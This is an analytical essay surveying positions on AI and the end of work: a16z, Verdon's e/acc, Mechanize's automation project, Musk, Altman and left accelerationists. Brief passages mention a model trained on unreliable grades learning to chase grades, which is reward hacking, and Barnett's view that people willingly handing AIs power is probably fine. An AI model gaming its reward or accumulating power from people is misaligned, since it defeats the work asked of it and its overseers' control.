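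His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has continued to make the argument in 2026. On 1 January it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation between the firm's two founders. According to Fortune (2026), Horowitz pointed out on another podcast that AI had been advancing since at least 2012, when it transformed computer vision, and that catastrophic job losses had not arrived. But the systems of 2012 labelled photographs, so their failure to replace office workers is weak evidence about systems that can do much of that work.

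George (2026), a partner at the firm, set out its full case in May in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He accuses pessimists of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He accepts that the price of thinking is collapsing, but expects people to want far more of it as a result. His main precedent is farming, which employed roughly a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017. Over that period output almost tripled, and the workers moved into other jobs.

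He also gives smaller examples. The United States lost about a million bookkeepers after spreadsheets arrived and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their workers' average weekly earnings rose from 87 to 99 percent of the overall average by 2025. These figures show that total employment can survive the decline of an occupation, but they are weaker evidence of how the workers themselves fared. The new analysts may not be the former bookkeepers, and average pay at travel agencies could have risen simply because the lowest-paid staff left.

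George concedes that researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau found entry-level jobs harder to get where AI could do much of the work, though they also found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people. He expects "adjustments and painful transitions" and supports retraining. Overall, he reads the early data as showing that AI has had almost no net effect on employment so far, apart from the construction jobs that data centres have created.

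He says he neither wants nor expects a "jobless future" in which people retire "fat and complacent", and he writes that AI "is not the end of work". The firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so it has a financial interest in calming fears about AI. That is a reason to check its evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. But George mostly argues that people will keep wanting new things, which leaves open whether people or machines will provide them.

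### Does it matter what nature favours?

Verdon's thermodynamic case faces a different objection. Even if the universe does favour systems that capture more energy, it does not follow that such systems are good or that anyone should help them. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. A reader commenting under Jezos and bayeslord's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Even if the doctor were right about the biology, that would not be a reason to let her die.

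In a debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, Verdon said that people like friendship because they evolved to, and Leahy accused him of mixing "is" and "ought". *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* defends Verdon on this point. The defence is fair, because explaining where a preference came from does not endorse it. But the objection does apply to the founding notes, in which Jezos and bayeslord infer what their movement should aim for from what thermodynamics favours.

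Verdon gave a more careful version of his ethics on Manifold. He argued that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether a living thing is likely to persist. Pain, for example, warns of danger. He reasoned that people should therefore aim for persistence itself and measure progress by the free energy civilisation captures, which physicists can define objectively. He thinks maximising pleasure would lead to slot machines and mindless video. He compared critics who find this view not human-centred enough to people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre.

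The comparison fails because observations could settle Galileo's argument about what moves around what, but they cannot show that captured energy matters more than the people who use it. The argument about signals also has a gap. Evolution probably gave people a liking for sex because it spreads genes, but couples who use contraception have not misunderstood their own goals. A commenter in *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* suspects e/acc of mistaking a proxy for the goal. People value growth because it has tended to make life better, but the commenter thinks e/acc pursues growth even where it makes life worse. Verdon would say that pleasure is the proxy and persistence the real goal. Their disagreement is about what is worth wanting, which physics cannot settle.

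In practice, Verdon often relies on ordinary human values. He told Hsu that suffering is not an objective thing in physics, but he also opposed strict control of AI because it would cause "a lot of suffering", and he promised longer and healthier lives. These are good reasons to want progress, with or without thermodynamics. They are also reasons to slow down whenever a particular kind of progress threatens people's lives.

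His other reply is that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". He summed up the choice as "accelerate or die", arguing that groups that adapt quickly will gain resources and influence, while those that stand still will fade away. He doubted that America and China would keep to an agreed pause, because he expected both to carry on in secret.

This argument has some merit, since a country that held back alone could lose power to one that did not, and good intentions would not protect it. But if progress were unstoppable, there would be little need for a movement to defend it. Verdon himself said that the world is more steerable than people think and that regulation would have gone badly if nobody had pushed back. Andreessen complains that fear of nuclear power prevented most of the reactors President Nixon wanted built by 2000. If he is right, political resistance held back a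 major source of energy in the world's richest country for half a century. Verdon can claim at most that technology advances in the long run, which leaves its speed and direction open.

Adaptive systems could survive without the people Verdon is addressing. He sees three main paths for humans. They can stay as they are and die out, change their genes quickly, or merge with machines. He also expects some machines to develop entirely separately from humans. He is at peace with all of this, but none of these paths would satisfy someone who wants human life to continue much as it is.

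Hsu suggested to Verdon that his critics would accept plenty of variance if they could remove the small chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that nobody can cut off the worst outcomes without losing the best ones, and he compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market. Investors, however, limit their losses all the time. A venture capital fund can back a hundred risky companies because it loses only its stake in each one that fails. This method would not work if a single failure could wipe out the fund and all its investors, and Verdon's critics fear that kind of failure from AI.

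### The movement in 2026

Verdon believes that his side has been winning the fight to stop governments over-regulating AI. "And we won, right? At least for now," he said, though he added that the pendulum might be swinging back. He approved of the Trump administration's light approach to AI policy up to that point, and he heard "straight up e/acc gospel" in Elon Musk's plans for SpaceX. These examples suggest that e/acc has influence, not that the administration or Musk belongs to the movement. Studio Dirt notes that e/acc describes itself as leaderless, and politicians and founders may have reached similar views for reasons of their own.

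According to Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon had gone to Berkeley, the stronghold of the people he calls doomers, and recorded the conversation for a documentary, *Machine God*. He said he wanted a synthesis with them and had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" who took the position opposite to the prevailing one so that others could settle somewhere between. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* had already described Verdon as more thoughtful than his online persona. This makes it hard to know how literally to take his slogans.

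One of his arguments against restricting AI involves hyperstition, an idea that comes true partly because people believe and repeat it. He thinks that people who dwell on dangerous AI make it more likely, for instance by training models to find weaknesses in computer systems. That can happen, but engineers also prevent accidents by thinking about them in advance.

Verdon's position on regulation has softened a little. Later in the same recording, he told one of the documentary's makers that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He wants only simple controls to come from the top of a society, because little information reaches it, and he gave the central bank's single interest rate as an example. For now, he still prefers no regulation of AI. He mainly fears that one company or country will have far more AI power than the rest, so he supports open-source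 models and wants everyone to own a computer and a personal AI that they control.

That is the closest Verdon came to saying how ordinary people would share in the gains. Owning a capable AI could help someone earn a living, but if everyone had one, its services might not sell for much. He did not discuss job losses or a basic income. Hsu asked what he would tell a talented young man who was barely functioning because of talk of doom. Verdon said the man should find the work that would most increase civilisation's use of energy, perhaps at a rocket company, an AI lab or a biotech firm.

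## Advocates of full automation: work ended as soon as possible

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched a company, Mechanize, in April 2025 to help bring about full automation. They think people without useful work would be free, whereas Andreessen thinks such people would live like zoo animals. The founders accept all four steps of the claim about work and say openly that wages will probably collapse on the way to full automation. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have promised something similar to much larger audiences, although both have also said that jobs will change as they always have.

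### What Mechanize set out to do

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study where AI is heading. In its launch announcement, Mechanize said it would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". It expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length in *You Better Mechanize*, including its estimate of the market, which is based on workers' total earnings of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

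Sellers of machines could not expect to collect all of those sums, which employers now pay to people. Suppose software and robots did all the world's present work at a hundredth of the cost, and competition kept their price close to that cost. The sellers would take in about $600 billion, and the other $59.4 trillion would go to consumers through lower prices or to employers through higher profits.

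Mechanize's product is narrower than its ambition. It sells reinforcement learning environments to leading AI labs and does not train models itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned good grades more likely. A typical task is to add a feature to a piece of software or find a bug in it. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes simulated offices with email inboxes, workplace chat, code editors and browsers. According to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), the company was reportedly working with Anthropic by September 2025 and offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

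The method needs a reliable way to grade the model's work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. A program can check a bug fix by running the code, but no comparable test shows whether a head teacher dealt well with a grieving family. If the grades are unreliable, the model will learn to get high grades rather than to do the job well.

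Physical work is another gap, since Besiroglu said the immediate focus was on white-collar jobs, not manual labour that would need robots.

Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", but he did not expect it to come very quickly. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, around the time of the launch, he and Erdil estimated that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive between 2040 and 2045.

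### The reaction to the launch

Many of the angriest replies came from people who worry about AI and had valued Epoch's research. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Another critic saw the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping to develop more capable AI.

Other critics, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the goal itself. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence as companies and governments stop needing them. He thought pursuing full automation quickly without an answer to this was as unwise as pursuing superintelligence quickly without a plan for controlling it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, expected full automation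 to be a "huge loss for most humans".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was more favourable. He wanted more effort to go into specialised AI and less into general superintelligence, and he saw automating labour tasks as a step in that direction. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. Ngo's argument is stronger, because the company promised to teach AI to complete long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change its priorities when something goes wrong, and an AI that can do all that can do much more than office work.

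Besiroglu denied that the founders had betrayed the AI safety community, because in his view they had never belonged to it. Barnett has since answered a version of Kulveit's objection. He thinks it would be bad for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for people to hand them power willingly through law and trade. He also argues that faster AI progress could save billions of lives through medicine, and that this justifies accepting what he considers a low risk of a violent takeover.

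Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about when superintelligence will arrive. He grants that speeding up office automation could make sense if superintelligence is twenty years away, because it would mostly bring useful services sooner. If superintelligence is close, the training data used to automate office work could hasten its arrival and leave less time to prepare. He believes it is close, and said that most people at the major labs disagreed with the founders' date of about 2045.

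Besiroglu's reply about wages changed most. In April 2025 he told TechCrunch that automation would raise people's wages because they would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". He added that people also receive rents, dividends and welfare payments, so they could be better off even if wages fell. Six months later this second point had become the main argument. The two statements are compatible if the first describes the period when machines can do only some jobs, since full automation, the company's stated goal, would leave no complementary roles.

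### "Life after work"

In *Life after work*, published on 21 October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that work should end as soon as possible. They assume that the automation of all human labour is inevitable, a premise they defend in a separate essay.

Their second premise is that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive. This follows from some standard economic models in which machines are perfect substitutes for people. Advocates volunteer this premise even though it concedes the point that worries most of their opponents.

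They also argue that output will multiply, because machines will still produce whatever people used to produce and companies can then add more machines. A human workforce takes decades to grow, but they think an AI workforce could quickly reach trillions of digital workers and robots. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate and say there is "no scenario" in which machines take most people's jobs without massive gains in GDP.

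That claim is too strong. If a machine does a $20-an-hour job for $19, the employer saves one dollar an hour and the worker loses twenty. If this happened across many occupations at once, many people could lose their jobs while the economy gained only a little. Barnett and his co-authors could answer that the machine's cost will fall from $19 an hour to $2, and over a few decades they may well be right. But displaced workers have to get through the years in between, and the essay doesn't discuss how long those might last.

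The fourth premise is that other income will replace wages. People already receive investment returns, rent, pensions and welfare, and in a much richer world these could grow enormously. Suppose someone earns $50,000 from a job and $2,000 from investments. If the wage falls to $1,000 and the investment income rises thirtyfold, their total income rises from $52,000 to $61,000. Someone with the same job but no investments is left with $1,000. Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where they expect governments to redistribute. As examples of what redistribution could achieve, they cite Qatar's generous treatment of its citizens and a possible public payment of over $150,000 a year to each American adult.

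They conclude that automation will "liberate people from work", so they can study, play games, see friends or travel. They also hope for mind uploading, fusion power and an end to ageing. They say their goal is to reach this future as soon as possible, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

The fall in wages and the rise in output follow fairly directly if machines can do everything cheaply. The fourth premise, like Kurzweil's forecast of a basic income, also depends on politics. Barnett and his co-authors support the premise with history.

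### The comparison with child labour

Their main historical example is the end of child labour. They write that children on traditional farms might help from the age of five, because families were too poor to let them play. Mechanical reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters then let people produce more food per hour, and factory machines made clothes and transport cheap. Families that no longer depended on their children's earnings stopped sending them to work. Governments set up mass schooling and banned most child labour, and people came to see childhood as a time for education and play. Barnett and colleagues grant that politics played a part, but think that new wealth made the change possible. They suggest that future laws might likewise treat human labour as unnecessary, or even inhumane.

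The comparison is good evidence that beliefs about who ought to work can change completely. Few people today would call a nine-year-old lazy for not having a job, or worry that childhood lacks dignity because it is unpaid. An adult who can't easily imagine being respected without a job may just be used to a society in which most adults need one.

The end of child labor is a much weaker model of how people would be supported. Children could stop earning because machines had made their parents' work more valuable, and the parents' higher wages supported them while they went to school. Full automation would end the parents' wages too. People would then have to be supported by the owners of machines or by a government that taxed those owners, and neither has a parent's reasons to care about a particular person.

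Families also had some choice about whether their children worked. A farmer in 1900 could usually have found useful work for a ten-year-old, but sent the child to school because the family could manage without the help. Under full automation, adults would stop working because nobody wanted to hire them, whether or not they had another income yet.

Machines did not always reduce child labour. Early spinning machines needed little strength to operate, so British cotton mill owners hired many children. Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, long before Britain was rich by modern standards. General wealth has not ended child labour everywhere. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024. Combine harvesters and power looms have existed for well over a century, but these children's families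 are poor and don't own them.

Parents and governments moved children from work to school partly to make them more productive adults, whereas an adult whom full automation retires at thirty is not being prepared for a better job. Pensioners might be a closer parallel, since many live well without working and don't plan to return, but most built up their claim to an income over decades of work.

### A fixed course and a reason to hurry

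Two weeks earlier, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in their essay on inevitability, *The future of AI is already written*, that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled the future course of civilisation. In their view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. The three founders compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than to the captain of a ship.

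Their first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The second kind is convergence between societies that had had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army, much as the Spanish did.

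They then discuss technologies that people have held back. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation's restraint shows little. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but cannot give it up. They think AI that replaces workers is such a technology because the number of human workers would no longer limit production. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

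In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies point by point. He observes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, and that the Incas loaded their llamas instead of hitching them to carts. He argues that renewable energy became competitive because governments subsidised it while it was still uneconomic. He also thinks nothing could refute the founders' rule, because they can say of any technology people gave up that its advantage was not decisive.

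Simultaneous invention suggests that the telephone would have arrived without Bell. It is weaker evidence about the direction of research, because Hall and Héroult were both already looking for a cheaper way to make aluminium. Nuclear weapons, the founders' best example, are also mixed evidence. States built and kept them, but have also cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no state has used one in war since 1945. People did not prevent the technology, but they have had a good deal of influence over its effects so far.

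Drago also raises the objection that Verdon faced, that an unstoppable cause needs no help. He compares the founders to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging people to start it. The objection is not quite fair, because Barnett and his co-authors say that full automation is inevitable but that its timing is still open. The timing can matter a great deal, as the young Yudkowsky argued by pointing to the number of people who die each day.

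But if the date of full automation can be changed, it can be delayed as well as brought forward. If bringing it forward by five years is worth a great effort, a five-year delay could also be worth a great deal to a country that used the time to prepare. The founders dismiss barriers because they "only delay the inevitable", yet their own company can only hasten it. To show that hurrying is better than waiting, they need an argument that the result will be good and that preparation would not make it much better.

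The first essay offers very little argument that the automated world would be good. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, counts only a paragraph and a half on the subject, with no evidence. "Life after work" supplies much of what was missing, but it makes no case against preparing first.

If the incentives are as strong as the founders believe, their own contribution also looks small, as anyone's does under Kurzweil's law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already building their own training environments in 2025.

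Mechanize's founders had a lot to gain from the idea. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reports that investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that in August Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff. By 12 September the deal was complete and Besiroglu was working at Google DeepMind, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Google mainly wanted help with coding, where its models had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its interest is fair evidence that Mechanize was good at teaching machines to program, but almost no evidence about whether work will end.

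### Musk on optional work

Elon Musk's companies develop AI and humanoid robots, so he too would profit from the future he describes. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak that eventually no job would be needed, though people could still have one for personal satisfaction. He expected a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, and compared working to growing vegetables in the garden when the shop already sells them. He was still talking about optional work and universal high income in July 2026.

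On 29 September 2026, Musk spoke to reporters outside the White House, beside President Trump. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* that he again predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal high income. He said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, could get. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." He recalled that "computer" was once a job title and that whole buildings of people used to calculate bank interest by hand, and argued that nobody wants that work back.

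The two messages are consistent if they describe different periods. Jobs might change for ten or twenty years, as they did for the bank clerks, and then become optional. The messages are also consistent if "jobs" in the later period means something people do because they enjoy it, like keeping up the vegetable garden in Musk's example.

On either reading, the bank clerks are a poor answer to the reporter. The clerks had other work to move to, but people would have none if AI and robots did everything, as Musk has repeatedly predicted. He could have given a better reply from his own theory, that people without jobs would pay for their healthcare out of their universal high income. That reply would have immediately raised the question of who pays the income and when it starts. Saying that "jobs have always changed" avoids that question, and it is also less alarming to say next to a president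 whose voters mostly live on wages.

### Altman, from falling wages to "fake jobs"

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses and plans to list on the stock market. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he predicted that AI would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. He expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero and power to shift from workers to owners. He warned that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing large companies and land and sharing the proceeds among all adult citizens.

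Altman's argument is close to that of "Life after work", which came four years later, but he also proposed a tax. Barnett and his co-authors expect redistribution to follow from existing trends, while Altman thought people would have to legislate it. He still thought people would discover new jobs, as they had after earlier technological revolutions, and would have much more freedom in choosing them.

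Altman's 2025 essays gave that last idea more prominence. In *Three Observations*, in February, he still worried that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong and might need early intervention. In *The Gentle Singularity*, in June, he conceded that whole classes of jobs would go away, but said the world would get richer so quickly that people could seriously consider policies they never could before. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think we have "fake jobs" and are only playing games, since we have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. He hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us, and had no doubt that they would feel important to the people doing them.

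In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that many people who do customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs to AI, and that nurses would be much less affected. He suggested that a lot of change might come in a short burst, but that long-run job turnover would not differ dramatically from the historical rate. In the hostile essay *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 writes that his tone later became even more optimistic, and attributes the change to the coming stock market listing, the public's dislike of AI and companies' discovery that AI can cost more than the workers it replaces.

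The motive is plausible, but self-interest could explain either message. In 2021, when OpenAI was trying to attract money and talent, it helped to say that AI would soon do almost everything. Now that the company has more than a billion users and the public is nervous, it has reason to be reassuring. Altman may also have changed his mind after watching people use AI for several years without mass unemployment.

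His example of the farmer shows that work can continue long after it has stopped being necessary for survival. Most people in rich countries already do things that a farmer a thousand years ago would not have recognised as work, and they do not find it pointless. But a yoga teacher gets paid because her pupils have incomes, and most of those incomes are wages from other jobs that machines cannot yet do more cheaply. If machines could do all of those jobs, the pupils would need another source of income to pay her. The fake jobs of the future therefore depend on something like the shared income that Altman proposed in 2021.

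## Left accelerationists: automation as a political demand

People would have to campaign and vote for a shared income like the one Altman proposed, and left accelerationists treat that campaign as the main task. They are the branch of accelerationism that made freedom from work an explicit goal. They think technology can let people work much less, but that employers will keep the gains unless an organised movement takes them.

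### The 2013 manifesto

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking in May 2013. "All of us want to work less," they wrote. They recalled Keynes's 1930 forecast that capitalism would cut the working day to three hours, and complained that work had instead spread into every part of life. Srnicek has since blamed long hours on a system of production that aims at endless accumulation rather than satisfying people's desires. A firm whose new machines finish the week's orders by Wednesday has more reason to look for new orders than to send its staff home.

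Srnicek and Williams also argued that capitalism holds technology back, with companies fighting over patents and selling slightly better versions of the same gadgets. Andreessen is just as impatient with slow progress, but he blames regulators. Srnicek and Williams credited Land with seeing how fast capitalism moves, but said that he "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves quickly in a direction that the search for profit has already set, whereas real acceleration would let people choose the direction.

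Left accelerationists wanted to take over existing factories, supply chains and computer networks and put them to common use. One of their models was Project Cybersyn, in which Chile's socialist government of the early 1970s used telex machines and a computer to help run nationalised industries. The 1973 coup ended the project, so it offers little evidence of whether such planning would have worked.

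Srnicek and Williams disagreed with "techno-utopians", who expect faster technology to overcome social conflict automatically. They called technology necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". They wanted the left to build institutions for developing ideas, as free-market economists had done through the Mont Pelerin Society after the Second World War. They also wanted popular control of the media and a new alliance of workers, including those in insecure jobs. Their manifesto supports founding a think tank or organising temporary staff as ways to bring the end of work closer, but it gives no reason to work long hours at an AI company.

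### Four demands that support one another

In their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out a programme with four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic.

They used "full automation" to mean automating as much work as possible. In Vice's *How to Welcome the Robots That Will Steal All Our Jobs*, Srnicek said that machines were still poor at care and creative work, and that most people would not want a robot to raise a child. He expected people to keep doing such work, with a basic income supporting parents who stay at home.

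He also said that much Chinese factory work could already be automated, but that companies preferred to exploit workers because labour was so cheap. This is why the book proposes raising minimum wages to speed up automation, in a passage quoted by The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016). Raising a worker's wage from $8 to $15 an hour, for example, would lead a company to replace them with a robot that costs $12 an hour to run. This reasoning fits what happened in China, where wages rose and, by 2024, factories were installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots. But they did so without any post-work movement, which suggests that capitalism holds back automation less than Srnicek and Williams thought.

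Srnicek wanted to cut the working week first to 35 or 30 hours and then further. The basic income would have to be enough to live on, go to everyone and supplement public services. He contrasted this with the economist Milton Friedman's version, which he described as a way to replace the welfare state with markets.

The last demand is aimed at the belief that people must suffer to deserve an income. Srnicek cited a finding that only about 13 percent of people worldwide feel engaged by their jobs, and concluded that most people hate their work. The finding doesn't show that, since a person can be bored at work without hating it.

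The philosopher Danaher's *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015) describes the demands as an integrated whole. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and new machines cut the labour it needs from 4,000 hours to 3,000. If the 40-hour week stays, 25 people lose their jobs. If everyone works 30 hours, all 100 keep their jobs but lose a quarter of their pay at the same hourly wage. A basic income could make up the loss, though voters who think everyone should earn a living may refuse to fund it. And a basic income without automation could leave nobody willing to do unpleasant but necessary jobs.

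Some of the demands can still succeed alone. France, for example, adopted a 35-hour standard week around 2000 without a basic income. Srnicek and Williams thought it best to pursue all four demands together, which is easier to defend than the idea that each is useless without the others.

Danaher doubts that the demands are consistent with one another. Train drivers can win a strike because London needs them to run the trains. If machines could drive the trains and do most other work, strikes would lose their force, so full automation would weaken the labour movement that is supposed to win the other demands.

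Srnicek and Williams could reply that workers should win the income and the shorter week while employers still need them. People would also keep their votes after losing the power to strike. But this reply depends heavily on the order of events, and it gives left accelerationists a reason to fear rapid automation. If machines improve faster than the movement grows, workers will have less to bargain with each year.

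The Pensive Quill's reviewer questions whether more automation is needed. He cites the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's estimate that male hunters in early societies worked three to four hours a day, and argues that social relations determine the length of the working day more than technology does. This is a good reason not to wait for perfect robots before shortening the working day. But those hunters had no hospitals or running water, and people who want both modern comforts and short hours will need a lot of machinery.

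### Bastani and things that cost almost nothing

The British journalist Aaron Bastani named the programme "fully automated luxury communism" in his 2019 book of that title. He starts from digital goods such as songs, which take work to record but cost almost nothing to copy. Bastani expects labour to become similarly cheap through AI and robots, energy through solar power, and minerals through asteroid mining. He hopes for the same in healthcare through gene editing and in food through meat grown from cells.

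He does not expect low costs to make these things free, because companies can use patents and other monopolies to keep prices up. He therefore wants the state to provide free housing, transport, education, healthcare and information to everyone, and he prefers these services to a basic income. Andreessen also hopes that many prices will fall towards zero, but he trusts competition to make companies pass the savings on.

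Some of Bastani's examples are much closer to reality than others. Solar panels have become very cheap, though people still have to pay for batteries and power lines. Asteroid mining barely exists. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back about 120 grams of an asteroid in 2023, on a mission that cost more than $1 billion. A mining company might collect far more per dollar than this scientific mission did, but it would need to collect many orders of magnitude more. *Android paranoia* describes left-wing books of this kind as often being both a prediction and a provocation to imagine an end to drudgery, in equal measure, and the asteroid chapter is probably best read as a provocation.

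### The disagreement with the other camps

Left accelerationists are closest to Mechanize's founders, who also want full automation but expect redistribution to follow from existing trends. Srnicek, by contrast, told Vice that capitalism "won't build a post-work future on its own" and needs a strong political movement to push it there. Without such a movement, he thought the future would probably be worse than the present.

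Andreessen disagrees with Srnicek and Williams about the goal as well, since he believes people ought to work and they want to weaken that ethic. They disagree with Verdon about control, because they call for economic planning and "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. More computing power would only partly answer Verdon's objection that planners know too little, because planners also need people to report honestly what they have and want.

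The political route has been hard so far. In the 2018 interview *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, Srnicek and Butler note that Srnicek's books had influenced the leadership of Britain's Labour Party. In 2019 Labour promised a 32-hour average working week within a decade, with no loss of pay, and lost the election heavily. Voters had many other reasons to reject the party, so the result is weak evidence about the policy itself, but it shows how much the programme depends on winning power.

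### Benanav's objection

The historian Aaron Benanav shares the hope for a society with much less toil but thinks Srnicek and Williams have misread the economy. In *Automation and the Future of Work 1*, he quotes their claim that the latest wave of automation is "poised" to transform the labour market drastically. He accepts that there are too few good jobs. But in *Automation and the Future of Work 2*, he argues that the problem is the wider economy creating too few new jobs, rather than machines destroying them unusually fast.

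He traces this to manufacturing, which stopped driving growth after countries spent decades building more factories than world markets could support. Services, where productivity rises slowly, did not replace it. Dublin Review of Books' *An End to Growth* quotes his conclusion that slower growth, "not technology-induced job destruction", has depressed the demand for labour.

A review of his book of the same title, *Automation and the Future of Work*, explains that if output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and demand for output by 2 percent, employment falls by about 1 percent. If demand rose by 5 percent instead, employment would grow by nearly 2 percent with the same productivity growth. A surge in automation should also speed up productivity growth, but in Japan that growth had dropped to about a fifth of its rate in the early 1970s, and in Germany to about half.

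Srnicek and Williams can reasonably reply that full automation is something they demand, and that slow productivity growth fits their complaint that capitalism fails to use technology fully. Sharing out the work also helps, whatever the cause of the shortage. In the example, cutting everyone's hours by 1 percent a year, or 24 minutes from a 40-hour week, would keep employment steady. But slow growth weakens their forecast of an imminent wave of automation and would make a generous basic income harder to pay for.

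Another reply is that Benanav's figures describe older machines. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) notes that his book contains virtually nothing on recent developments in automation and AI. This omission matters more now than it did in 2021. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a software engineer dreads hearing his colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude then solves in minutes problems that the team might once have discussed for more than an hour.

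Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reduces the dispute about AI and jobs to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Benanav's evidence of slow growth is still useful on job creation, but productivity figures from before 2020 are out of date on what AI can do. Benanav also expects automation to destroy more jobs, according to the Dublin Review of Books.

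Even if his account of the past is right, it may give little reassurance about the future. If AI raised productivity growth to 6 percent a year while demand kept growing at 2 percent, employment would fall by almost 4 percent a year, and by about a third in ten years. Cheaper goods would probably make demand grow faster than 2 percent, as George argues. But if Benanav is right that the economy has lost its ability to create good jobs, rapid automation would do more damage than in a fast-growing economy.

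### The left and AI in 2025 and 2026

Some politicians on the left have taken up parts of the old programme because they fear AI. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. In 2026 he proposed that the big AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

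Some socialists oppose even nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as "a weapon of class war from above" and calls for a socialist movement against it. It argues that workers can bargain over pay because they know things their employers need, and that investors spend billions on AI to get that knowledge more cheaply. On this view, a change of ownership would not change the technology's purpose.

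This contradicts the 2013 manifesto, which assumed that a different society could put capitalist technology to better use. The objection has force against Sanders's fund, because a fund that depends on AI profits gains when companies replace their staff. It is weaker against public ownership in general. A public health service could choose to use the same AI to shorten its nurses' shifts without cutting their pay.

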